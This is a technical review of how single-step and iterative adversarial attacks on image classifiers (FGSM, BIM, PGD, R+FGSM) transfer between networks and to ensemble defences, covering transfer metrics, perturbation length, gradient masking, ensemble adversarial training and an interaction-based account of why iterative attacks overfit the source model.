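# Transfer of Iterative and Single-Step Adversarial Attacks to Feature-Ensemble Defences

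## Single-step attacks, iterative attacks and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph that the model classified correctly before the attacker shifted each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed on one model also causes errors in another model with a different design or different training data. The source model, or surrogate, is the model on which the attacker computes the change, and the target model is the one that receives the finished input. Transfer is a security problem because an attacker who cannot inspect a deployed system can build a surrogate, attack it and send the resulting inputs to the deployed system.

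Most attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's error would grow with a small change in each pixel. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and makes the largest allowed change in that direction. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Iterative attacks are more effective against the source model, but in several experiments, beginning in 2016 with measurements on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), single-step attacks transferred more often. Defences that pool several models or several kinds of features complicate the comparison because an attack must transfer to several targets at once. The results also depend heavily on how success and the size of a change are measured, and published studies differ on both.

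### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

A threat model states an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute a claim that a model resists adversarial examples.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, and a targeted attacker wants a particular one. The difference matters when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They therefore also targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

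A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attacker may go. In its commonest form no single pixel may move by more than ε:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and ‖·‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest change in any one coordinate. A budget of 8/255 lets each coordinate shift by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and some papers write it as ε = 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit describes real attackers poorly, but they defend it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

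A white-box attacker has the target's design and parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access, although some can query the target and read its outputs. A transfer attacker is a black-box attacker who computes the attack entirely on a source model. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against less informed attackers to be of very limited use. Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system's design and that only the key is secret.

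Gradient masking is a common failure that shows why adaptive tests matter. The defence's gradients become unreliable for finding adversarial examples that still exist nearby, so a standard white-box attack fails and the defence looks strong. The guide recommends also testing with transferred examples, because they are made using another model's gradients. Surviving them is weaker evidence than surviving a white-box attack, since resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a transfer attacker, but not the reverse.

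### One gradient or many

The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each coordinate of x. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so each coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, the most the budget allows.

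Using only the signs of the gradient's entries is the best possible choice if the loss is linear across the allowed region. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for coordinate i. The attacker can maximise each product separately. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the largest value is ε|gᵢ|, reached when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). If there are d coordinates and the average size of an entry is m, the total gain is εmd. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples. The gain grows with d while the largest single change stays at ε, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression, which is a linear model. For deep networks it is an approximation, but often an adequate one. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked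 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned this into an iterative attack, which they called the basic iterative method (BIM) and which others call I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. After every step, Clip moves any coordinate that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 100 may range from 92 to 108, so if a step carries it to 110, Clip returns it to 108. A pixel of brightness 3 may range only from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot be negative. The original experiments set α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16. Many later studies fix the number of steps T and set α = ε/T.

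Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adds a random start:

x₀ = x + u,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Each coordinate of u is a random number between −ε and ε. The projection Π replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits each coordinate separately, that nearest point is the clipped one, so Π and Clip are equivalent and the random start is the only real difference between the attacks. The random start is meant to escape a misleading gradient at the original input, and repeated starts let the attacker search different parts of the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 starts on each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The final losses clustered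 tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss.

A single-step attack can also have a random start. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) took a small random step before computing the single gradient, and their attack did considerably better than plain FGSM at the same budget. A targeted version of any of these attacks replaces y with the target label and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

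In a white-box attack, where the attacker can compute the model's gradients, more steps should help. Carlini and colleagues advise that an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one in this setting is probably faulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that, on an ImageNet network, FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images, while an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded on more than 99%. More steps do not necessarily help with transfer, where the source model's gradient is only a rough guide to the target's. Iterative and single-step attacks also perturb images in largely different directions. On a standard ImageNet network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.13 between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

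### Feature representations, probes and ensembles

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers a layer computes are a feature representation of the input. A hand-designed formula can also produce one. For a program file, the representation might consist of the file's size, the number of functions it imports and some statistics about its bytes.

To find out which class a layer's features support, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer alone:

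p = softmax(Wh + b)

The vector h holds the layer's features, W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b but not the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes along ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier built from 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. On an attacked image, probes can show at what depth the features begin to favour a wrong class. They measure only how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at that depth, so they don't prove that later layers use the same information.

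A feature-ensemble defence bases its decision on predictions from several feature representations. These may come from several models. For example, *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) combines networks between which attacks transfer poorly and takes a majority vote. If an attack fools one network of three, the vote is still correct as long as the other two are.

The representations may also come from several layers of one model. The defender trains a classifier on each chosen layer, much like a probe, except that its prediction counts towards the final answer. This takes less compute than training separate networks, but the layers are not independent, because a disturbance in an early layer passes to all the later ones.

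The features may also be hand-designed, as in many malware detectors. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, each using statistics computed from a program file. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so the researchers computed their perturbations on a small neural network they had trained to imitate the forest.

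### Counting successes

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model. To measure it, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked 1,000 images, kept those that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and counted how many of these the target misclassified. The rate is therefore P(target wrong | source fooled). *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that without conditioning on the source being fooled, the rate would also depend on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack worked on the source.

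Papers still differ in the details of how they count transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues use only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, so that errors the target model would have made anyway are not counted as transfer. For targeted attacks, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts an example only if both models assign it to the class the attacker chose.

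The attack success rate is the share of all attacked inputs that the tested model gets wrong, whether or not they fooled the source. Papers use similar names for different measures. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fooling rate" for the conditional measure, which counts only inputs that fooled the source, while *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) gives "fooling ratio" as another name for the attack success rate.

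An attack's measured success rate also depends on which inputs are counted. Alevcan and colleagues count every test file, and their forest classifies 88.2% of files correctly without an attack, so an attack that changed nothing would score 11.8%. The 18.9% they report for FGSM at their smallest budget is only 7.1 percentage points higher.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% if they are measured on the same inputs. The attack has to be stated because accuracy varies with it. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones. Any such figure is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

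The normalised transfer score divides the success rate on the target by the success rate on the source. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used it for detectors of manipulated images and noted that it can exceed 1 when the target is easier to fool than the source. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which FGSM fooled its ResNet-50 source on 49.2% of images and a VGG-16 target on 54.6%, a score of 1.11. I-FGSM fooled the source on 99.6% and the target on 36.5%, a score of 0.37. FGSM's score is three times as high, but it caused only one and a half times as many errors on the target, and the rest of the gap comes from its lower success rate on the source.

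Alevcan and colleagues report both target success rates and normalised scores. Dividing the target success rate by the normalised score gives the success rate on the source, which is about 0.66 for both FGSM and PGD at every budget, although they write that it rises with ε. Their normalised scores are therefore the target success rates divided by a constant, so the scores are not separate evidence that PGD fits the source too closely.

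The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose an attacker perturbs the same 1,000 images with a single-step attack and, separately, with a ten-step attack, and every image that fools the target also fools the source.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the source | 600 | 990 |
| Of these, images that also fool the target | 240 | 297 |
| Transfer rate | 40% | 30% |
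| Attack success rate on the target | 24% | 29.7% |

The single-step attack has a higher transfer rate, but the ten-step attack has higher attack success. The transfer rate matters to an attacker who tests each image on the source first and sends only those that work, while an attacker who sends every image gets 57 more errors from the ten-step attack. The two transfer rates also describe different sets of images. The 600 images on which a single step fools the source are probably easier to attack than the other 390, which need ten steps. A fairer comparison would use only the images on which both attacks fool the source.

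In this example the normalised score equals the transfer rate (24/60 is 0.40). The two differ once some images fool the target but not the source. If 60 of the 400 images on which the single step failed against the source fooled the target, its attack success would rise to 30% and its normalised score to 0.50, while its transfer rate stayed at 40%. The single step would then lead on every measure, though only slightly on attack success. The ten-step attack failed against the source on only 10 images, so it can gain almost nothing in this way. The choice of measure can make a large difference in real data too. In one ImageNet comparison by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1 when all the attacked images are counted.

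### Equal ε, unequal length

ε limits only the largest change to any coordinate, so perturbations with the same ε can differ in Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most comparisons still give single-step and iterative attacks the same ε and treat them as equally strong. FGSM moves nearly every coordinate by the full ε, so its perturbation has a length close to ε√d, the maximum for d coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. At ε = 8/255, the length is therefore about 55.4 × 8/255, or 1.74.

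An iterative perturbation usually leaves some coordinates short of the full ε because the gradient can change sign between steps. With ten steps of ε/10, a coordinate moves the full ε only if all ten steps have the same sign. Seven steps up and three down move it by only 0.4ε.

The size of the shortfall depends on the settings. Ravikumar and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and measured average lengths between 1.41 and 1.57, which is 10% to 19% below the maximum. In the malware study, PGD's perturbations were 16% shorter than FGSM's at the smallest budget and 23% shorter at the largest. The difference can be far greater on ImageNet. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) used ε = 16 and expressed length as the root-mean-square change per coordinate. This was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for variants with momentum,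 which carry part of each step's direction into the next. FGSM comes close to the full 16.

Longer perturbations tend to transfer better, which may explain some of FGSM's advantage over PGD. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length on seven iterative optimisation methods, using four source models and nine targets. When they stopped every method at a root-mean-square change of 15, almost all transferred about equally well. They also attribute FGSM's advantage to length, but they did not include FGSM in this matched-length test.

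Zhang and colleagues kept the step size of I-FGSM fixed and ran the attack for more steps. Its perturbations grew longer and transferred better from ResNet-50, and with enough steps they transferred better than FGSM's. Zhang and colleagues concluded that length cannot be the only factor, since FGSM's perturbations are already close to the maximum length the budget allows.

One remedy is to stop comparing attacks at a single ε. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports attack success as a function of Euclidean distortion, so readers can compare two attacks at the same perturbation length. Fixed budgets remain common, however. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives its iterative attacks ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255, so an I-FGSM perturbation can match FGSM's length only if no pixel changes direction between steps.

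## The first ImageNet measurements: one step transferred more often

The finding that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. In that paper, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network to resist attack and also measured how often attacks transferred between ordinary networks. Because iterative attacks transferred less often, they inferred that a network able to resist only single-step attacks would still have some protection against an attacker without access to it. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues found that such a network was much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than this reasoning implied. But they also found that FGSM, a single-step attack, transferred better than the iterative attacks of the time.

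### Four Inception networks

The 2016 comparison used four networks from Inception, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Networks A and B were Inception v3 and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Network C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its total input. Network D was Inception v4, a later design. For each pair of source and target, Kurakin and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random, used the source to make adversarial versions with ε = 16, and ran both networks on them. They calculated the transfer rate using only the images on which the attack had fooled the source.

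The measurements compared FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and an iterative least-likely-class attack. Like BIM, the last takes 20 steps of one brightness level each, but each step raises the probability of the class to which the source network assigned the lowest probability. Any wrong label from the target network still counted as a success. The table gives averages over the twelve pairs of different networks, with the range in parentheses.

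| Attack | Errors on the source, all images | Transfer rate, after the filter | Errors on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% (62–70%) | 54% (47–59%) | 51% (45–55%) |
| BIM | 76% (73–79%) | 39% (30–46%) | 46% (40–51%) |
| Iterative least-likely class | over 99% | 12% (9–15%) | 31% (27–35%) |

FGSM had a higher transfer rate than BIM in all twelve pairs, by 10 to 21 percentage points. The gap was larger when a prediction counted as an error only if the correct label was not among the network's five most probable classes. By that measure, the average transfer rates were 44% for FGSM, 14% for BIM and 6% for the least-likely-class attack.

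The attacks that most often fooled the source model transferred least often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that success on the source and transferability might be inversely related, but they did not investigate this. They proposed, as one possible explanation, that iterative methods overfit to the source model's particular parameters.

They also varied the perturbation budget. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

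### Counting every attacked image

Counting all 1,000 images reduces FGSM's average lead over BIM from 15 points to 5. FGSM still leads in every pair, but in some by only 1 to 3 points. An error rate near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so any one of the smallest leads could be due to chance.

The gap is wider after the filter partly because FGSM succeeds less often on the source. The Inception v3 networks misclassify about 22% of images without any attack. If those images stay misclassified, FGSM newly fools the source on about 440 of 1,000 images and BIM on about 540. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives roughly 240 transferred examples for FGSM and 210 for BIM. FGSM still produces more, but only by about 3 per 100 images attacked.

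The least-likely-class attack fooled the source network almost every time, but it raised the error rate of the other Inception v3 networks only about 10 points above the same 22%, compared with 26 points for BIM and 30 for FGSM.

BIM was also surprisingly weak against its own source model, which misclassified 73% to 79% of the attacked images, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten steps of the same method fooled a ResNet-50 source on 99.6% of images. The networks and images differ, but the contrast suggests that the 2016 attack was weaker than an iterative attack can be. Its lower transfer rate may therefore be due as much to that version of BIM as to iteration in general.

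### How single-step training distorts the gradient

To protect an Inception v3 network, Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with single-step examples, computed on the current network and aimed at the least likely class. Accuracy against this attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a percentage point. But accuracy against the iterative least-likely-class attack was only 1.5%. Because iterative examples rarely transferred, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had "indirect robustness" against black-box attackers.

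Kurakin and colleagues had already found one way a network can exploit single-step training. A network trained on ordinary FGSM examples correctly classified 87.0% of attacked images but only 76.6% of clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and avoided it by aiming the attack at the least likely class, which does not require the correct label.

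Tramèr and colleagues identified a problem that this precaution does not solve. Single-step adversarial training minimises the average of

L(h(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(h(x), y))), y)

where h is the network and L its loss. The network h appears twice, once as the classifier of the attacked image and once as the source of the gradient that produces it. Training can therefore lower this quantity in two ways. The network can learn to classify every nearby image correctly, or it can change its loss around each training image so that the gradient there points somewhere harmless. In the second case the attack produces weak examples, the network classifies them easily and the training loss is just as low.

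As an example of the second outcome, suppose that the loss is high some distance to the right of an image and low to the left. A small ripple in the loss at the image can make the gradient there point left. A single full-sized step then goes left and does no damage. An attacker who takes the direction from another network, whose loss has no such ripple, can still reach the high loss on the right. This is a case of gradient masking, and it explains how a network can seem to resist white-box single-step attacks while transferred ones still succeed.

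Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in the network from 2016. A single step achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so their directions became almost unrelated. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the standard network's, so a flat loss around the image could not explain these results.

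They then transferred single-step least-likely-class examples between five networks, using 10,000 images and ε = 16/256. Inception-ResNet v2 is an Inception design with added connections that skip some layers. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each target misclassified. Bold entries are white-box attacks.

| Target | Source: v4 | Source: v3 | Source: v3, adversarially trained | Source: Inception-ResNet v2 | Source: Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
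|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | **60.2** | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Inception v3 | 43.8 | **69.6** | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 36.3 | 35.6 | **26.6** | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | **50.7** | 31.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | **21.4** |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. A single-step attack using the network's own gradient raises this by less than 5 points, while attacks computed on the other four networks raise it by 13 to 14. A single-step attacker who uses the network's own parameters therefore does worse than one who uses another network's. Adversarially trained networks are also poor sources of attacks on other networks. For example, examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 cause fewer errors on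 Inception v4 than those computed on the standard version (31.1% against 39.2%), as we would expect if adversarial training had degraded the gradient itself.

In the 2016 comparison, the iterative least-likely-class attack differs from FGSM in both the number of steps and the goal, so either could explain its poor transfer. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a single-step attack with the least-likely-class goal, which helps separate the two effects. When the attacks are transferred from Inception v3 to v4, the target's error rate is 45% to 48% for FGSM, 39% for the single-step least-likely-class attack and 27% to 29% for the iterative one. In the other direction, the rates are 47% to 51%, 44% and 30% to 31%. The figures come from two experiments with different samples of images, but in both directions adding steps reduced transfer more than changing the goal did.

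### One gradient from a random starting point

If the distortion is confined to the immediate surroundings of each image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea and called the FGSM version R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N),  x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

N is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, so each pixel value first moves up or down by α at random. The attack then uses the rest of the budget to step in the direction of the gradient at the new point. They set α to half of ε and again targeted the least likely class on ImageNet.

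This attack was stronger on all five networks when they were the source. Error rates rose from 69.6% to 80.0% on the standard Inception v3 and from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained one. On the trained network, it also beat an iterative attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful there than a gradient step.

However, the attack transferred less well. It caused a lower error rate than the plain single step for all 20 pairs of different networks, by 4.4 points on average. The difference was only 1 to 4 points between undefended networks, but it was larger when the attacker used an adversarially trained source against an undefended target. For example, with the adversarially trained Inception v3 as the source, the random step more than doubled the errors on the source but cut those on Inception v4 from 31.1% to 23.2%.

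An attack can therefore become stronger on the source network and weaker on others without computing more gradients. This suggests that using a single gradient is not enough to make a perturbation transfer well, and it means that repeated updating cannot be the only cause of poor transfer.

The perturbation's length may be part of the explanation. With α = ε/2, each pixel value moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction given by the gradient. The two moves add up to a change of ε if they have the same sign and cancel if they have opposite signs. When the signs are independent, about half of the values do not change, and the perturbation's Euclidean length is ε√(d/2), or about 71% of the length of a plain single step. Tramèr and colleagues did not compare the attacks at equal length, so their results do not separate the effect of the shorter perturbation from that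 of the different gradient.

They also used R+FGSM for adversarial training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The resulting network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes a later finding that FGSM with a random start can train networks that withstand PGD. In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to careful tuning of the step sizes and to stopping training early.

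### Training on other networks' perturbations

In ensemble adversarial training, the defender computes some of the perturbations on other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. The new network cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the examples correctly. The method produces a single network, and the other networks only supply training examples. They take no part in the final decision, which distinguishes the method from a feature-ensemble defence.

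Tramèr and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks and one Inception-ResNet v2 in this way. Half of the images in each batch were single-step least-likely-class examples, and the source alternated at random between the network in training and one of two or three fixed networks. They generated the test attacks on three networks that had played no part in training, Inception v4 and two ResNets. Running five attacks, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, on each network and on all three together gave 20 transfer attacks. The table reports the highest error rate among the 20.

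| Network and training | Errors on clean images | Errors under white-box single step | Errors under worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
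| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the new method cut the error rate under the worst transfer attack by about 7 percentage points for both designs. The error rate under white-box single-step attacks rose, partly because the networks saw fewer such examples in training. Adding a third fixed network gave little extra protection against transfer attacks and raised the error rate under the white-box single-step attack by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and little from the variety of the attacks. The method gave no real protection against white-box iterative attacks.

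FGSM was the strongest transfer attack, and the iterative attacks were less effective. Attacking all three test networks at once worked no better than attacking them one at a time.

On MNIST the gains were less consistent. With one fixed network, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% for one design but rose from 32.5% to 38.6% for another. With three fixed networks, the second design's error fell to 29.8%.

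The Inception-ResNet v2 network ranked first of 70 entries in the first development round of a defence competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Its average accuracy was 95.3% against the other competitors' attacks, compared with 97.9% on the unaltered images, which the organisers had deliberately chosen to be easy.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that if a network resists the fixed attacks it trained on, its error against a future attack is bounded, provided that attack is not much stronger on average. Stronger attacks soon appeared, and in a note of April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues report that transfer attacks using momentum, altered copies of the image or a different way of computing gradients in ResNets had greatly reduced the protection from ensemble adversarial training. The best of these attacks cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22% at ε = 16/255, compared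 with 73% under the worst attack in the original tests. Ensemble adversarial training still helped somewhat against the new attacks, but according to the note, training on multi-step attacks was by then the better method.

### What the early comparisons left untested

Both studies used the same ε for every attack but did not match the lengths of the perturbations, so some of FGSM's lead may be due to its longer perturbations.

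Neither study tuned its iterative attacks for transfer, and later studies disagree about whether more steps help. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet networks, found that I-FGSM usually transferred better with fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues found that more steps improved transfer when the step size was held constant, and that larger steps improved it when the number of steps was held constant. They attributed I-FGSM's poor results to too few steps, contrary to the usual explanation that too many steps cause overfitting.

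The 2016 step rule can also transfer well. Seiler, Trautmann and Kerschke (2020), in *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries*, used the same rule with six copies of a VGG network, an older convolutional design, with smaller images and 100 classes. They kept the images that fooled every source network and tested them on a copy they had not attacked. Its accuracy was 23.8% with one source, 4.1% with three and 0.9% with five. Even with one source, the error rate was 76%, well above BIM's highest transfer rate of 46% in the 2016 experiments. Images that fool five networks at once are probably easier to attack in the first place, which would account for part of the improvement. The experiment did not include FGSM, so it does not show which attack would have transferred better.

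Both studies also tested a narrow range of networks. The 2016 study used only Inception designs, and Tramèr and colleagues added ResNets as sources for their final tests. Neither study covered vision transformers, which appeared later and process an image as a sequence of patches, or attacked a defence that pools the predictions of several networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on the NIPS contest, notes that the share of examples that transfer can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and data.

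The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has since extended the comparison to transformers. With a ResNet-50 source, FGSM caused more errors than ten-step I-FGSM on all four transformers tested, but only by 2 to 4 points, and neither attack fooled any of them on more than 20% of images. FGSM also led by 15 to 18 points on the three other convolutional networks. It led on all five defences too, though by less than a point on two of them. With momentum added, I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM on 11 of these 12 targets.

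## Why more steps can fit the source model too closely

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks might overfit to the source model, but they did not explain how. Two later papers describe a possible mechanism. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) found that perturbations transferred less well when their parts depended more strongly on one another. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work and derived a formula for the direction that repeated gradient steps take. According to the formula, an iterative attack tends towards directions in which the source model's loss curves upwards. This harms transfer only if the target's loss does not curve in the same way, and experiments that vary the number of steps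 give conflicting results on whether it does.

### Interactions between perturbed pixels

Both papers treat the pixels of a perturbation as players in a cooperative game, in which the reward is the damage to the source model's prediction. For a set S of pixels, let v(S) be the increase in the source's loss when the attacker perturbs only those pixels. The interaction between pixels a and b is

I(a, b) = mean over S of [v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)]

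S ranges over all sets of other pixels, and every set size has equal weight. Suppose that, with no other pixel perturbed, changing a raises the loss by 1, changing b raises it by 1 and changing both raises it by 3. The bracket is then 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The interaction is positive when changing both pixels raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, as might happen if both belong to an edge that the perturbation draws into the image, and negative when their effects partly cancel.

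The number of sets makes a direct calculation impossible. Even after the researchers divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and treated each square as one unit, a single pair of squares left 2²⁵⁴ possible sets. But they needed only the average over all pairs, and there most of the terms cancel:

mean I = 1/(n − 1) · mean over a of {[v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{a})] − [v({a}) − v(∅)]}

Ω is the set of all n units. The expression in braces compares what unit a adds alone with what it adds when every other unit is present. For 256 squares, this takes 514 model evaluations per image.

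To test how interaction relates to transfer, Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet images on two ResNets and two DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block). They varied the penalty on the perturbation's size to produce different perturbations for each image, and stopped every attack when its perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. They then measured how far each perturbation moved the target's scores towards a wrong class. Average interaction on the source and average effect on the target had a strong negative correlation, both from ResNets to DenseNets and from DenseNets to ResNets. However, all the perturbations came from iterative attacks, so the experiment does not directly compare single-step attacks with iterative ones.

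Wang, Ren and colleagues also measured a mean interaction of 0.42 for PGD on ResNet-34. The mean was only 0.10 for an attack that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and this attack transferred better to all seven targets. The same held for the other three sources. The measure is less useful for comparing source models. PGD's mean interaction was 0.91 on DenseNet-121, more than twice the figure for ResNet-34, yet PGD transferred better from DenseNet-121 to every target.

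To test the role of interactions more directly, the researchers added a penalty on them to PGD and ran it for 100 steps with ε = 16/255. In the 2022 experiments, success against Inception v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7% with DenseNet-201 as the source. Longer perturbations might explain part of this gain, but the penalty also helped when the budget limited their Euclidean length, raising success against Inception v4 from 60.0% to 81.8% with ResNet-34 as the source.

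### How repeated steps amplify curvature

Near the original image x, a quadratic function approximates the loss:

Loss(x + δ) ≈ Loss(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g is the gradient at x. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. If we put this approximation into the definition of interaction, the terms in g cancel and leave

I(a, b) = H(a, b) · δ(a) · δ(b)

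The interactions between all pairs of pixels, including each pixel's interaction with itself, sum to δᵀHδ. A linear loss therefore has no interactions, and a perturbation has large interactions when it lies along directions in which the loss curves strongly upwards.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions that can be analysed separately, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature along each. Let γ be the gradient's component along one of these directions, and cₜ the perturbation's component after t steps. The slope at that point is γ + λcₜ, so a plain gradient step of size α gives

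cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + α(γ + λcₜ) = (1 + αλ)cₜ + αγ

This works like a savings account with a regular deposit of αγ and an interest rate of αλ. Starting from zero, the attack reaches αγ after one step and αγ[1 + (1 + αλ)] after two. After m steps, the geometric series adds up to

cₘ = γ · ((1 + αλ)ᵐ − 1)/λ

When λ = 0 there is no compounding, and the result is αmγ. A single step of size αm gives this result in every direction, whatever the curvature.

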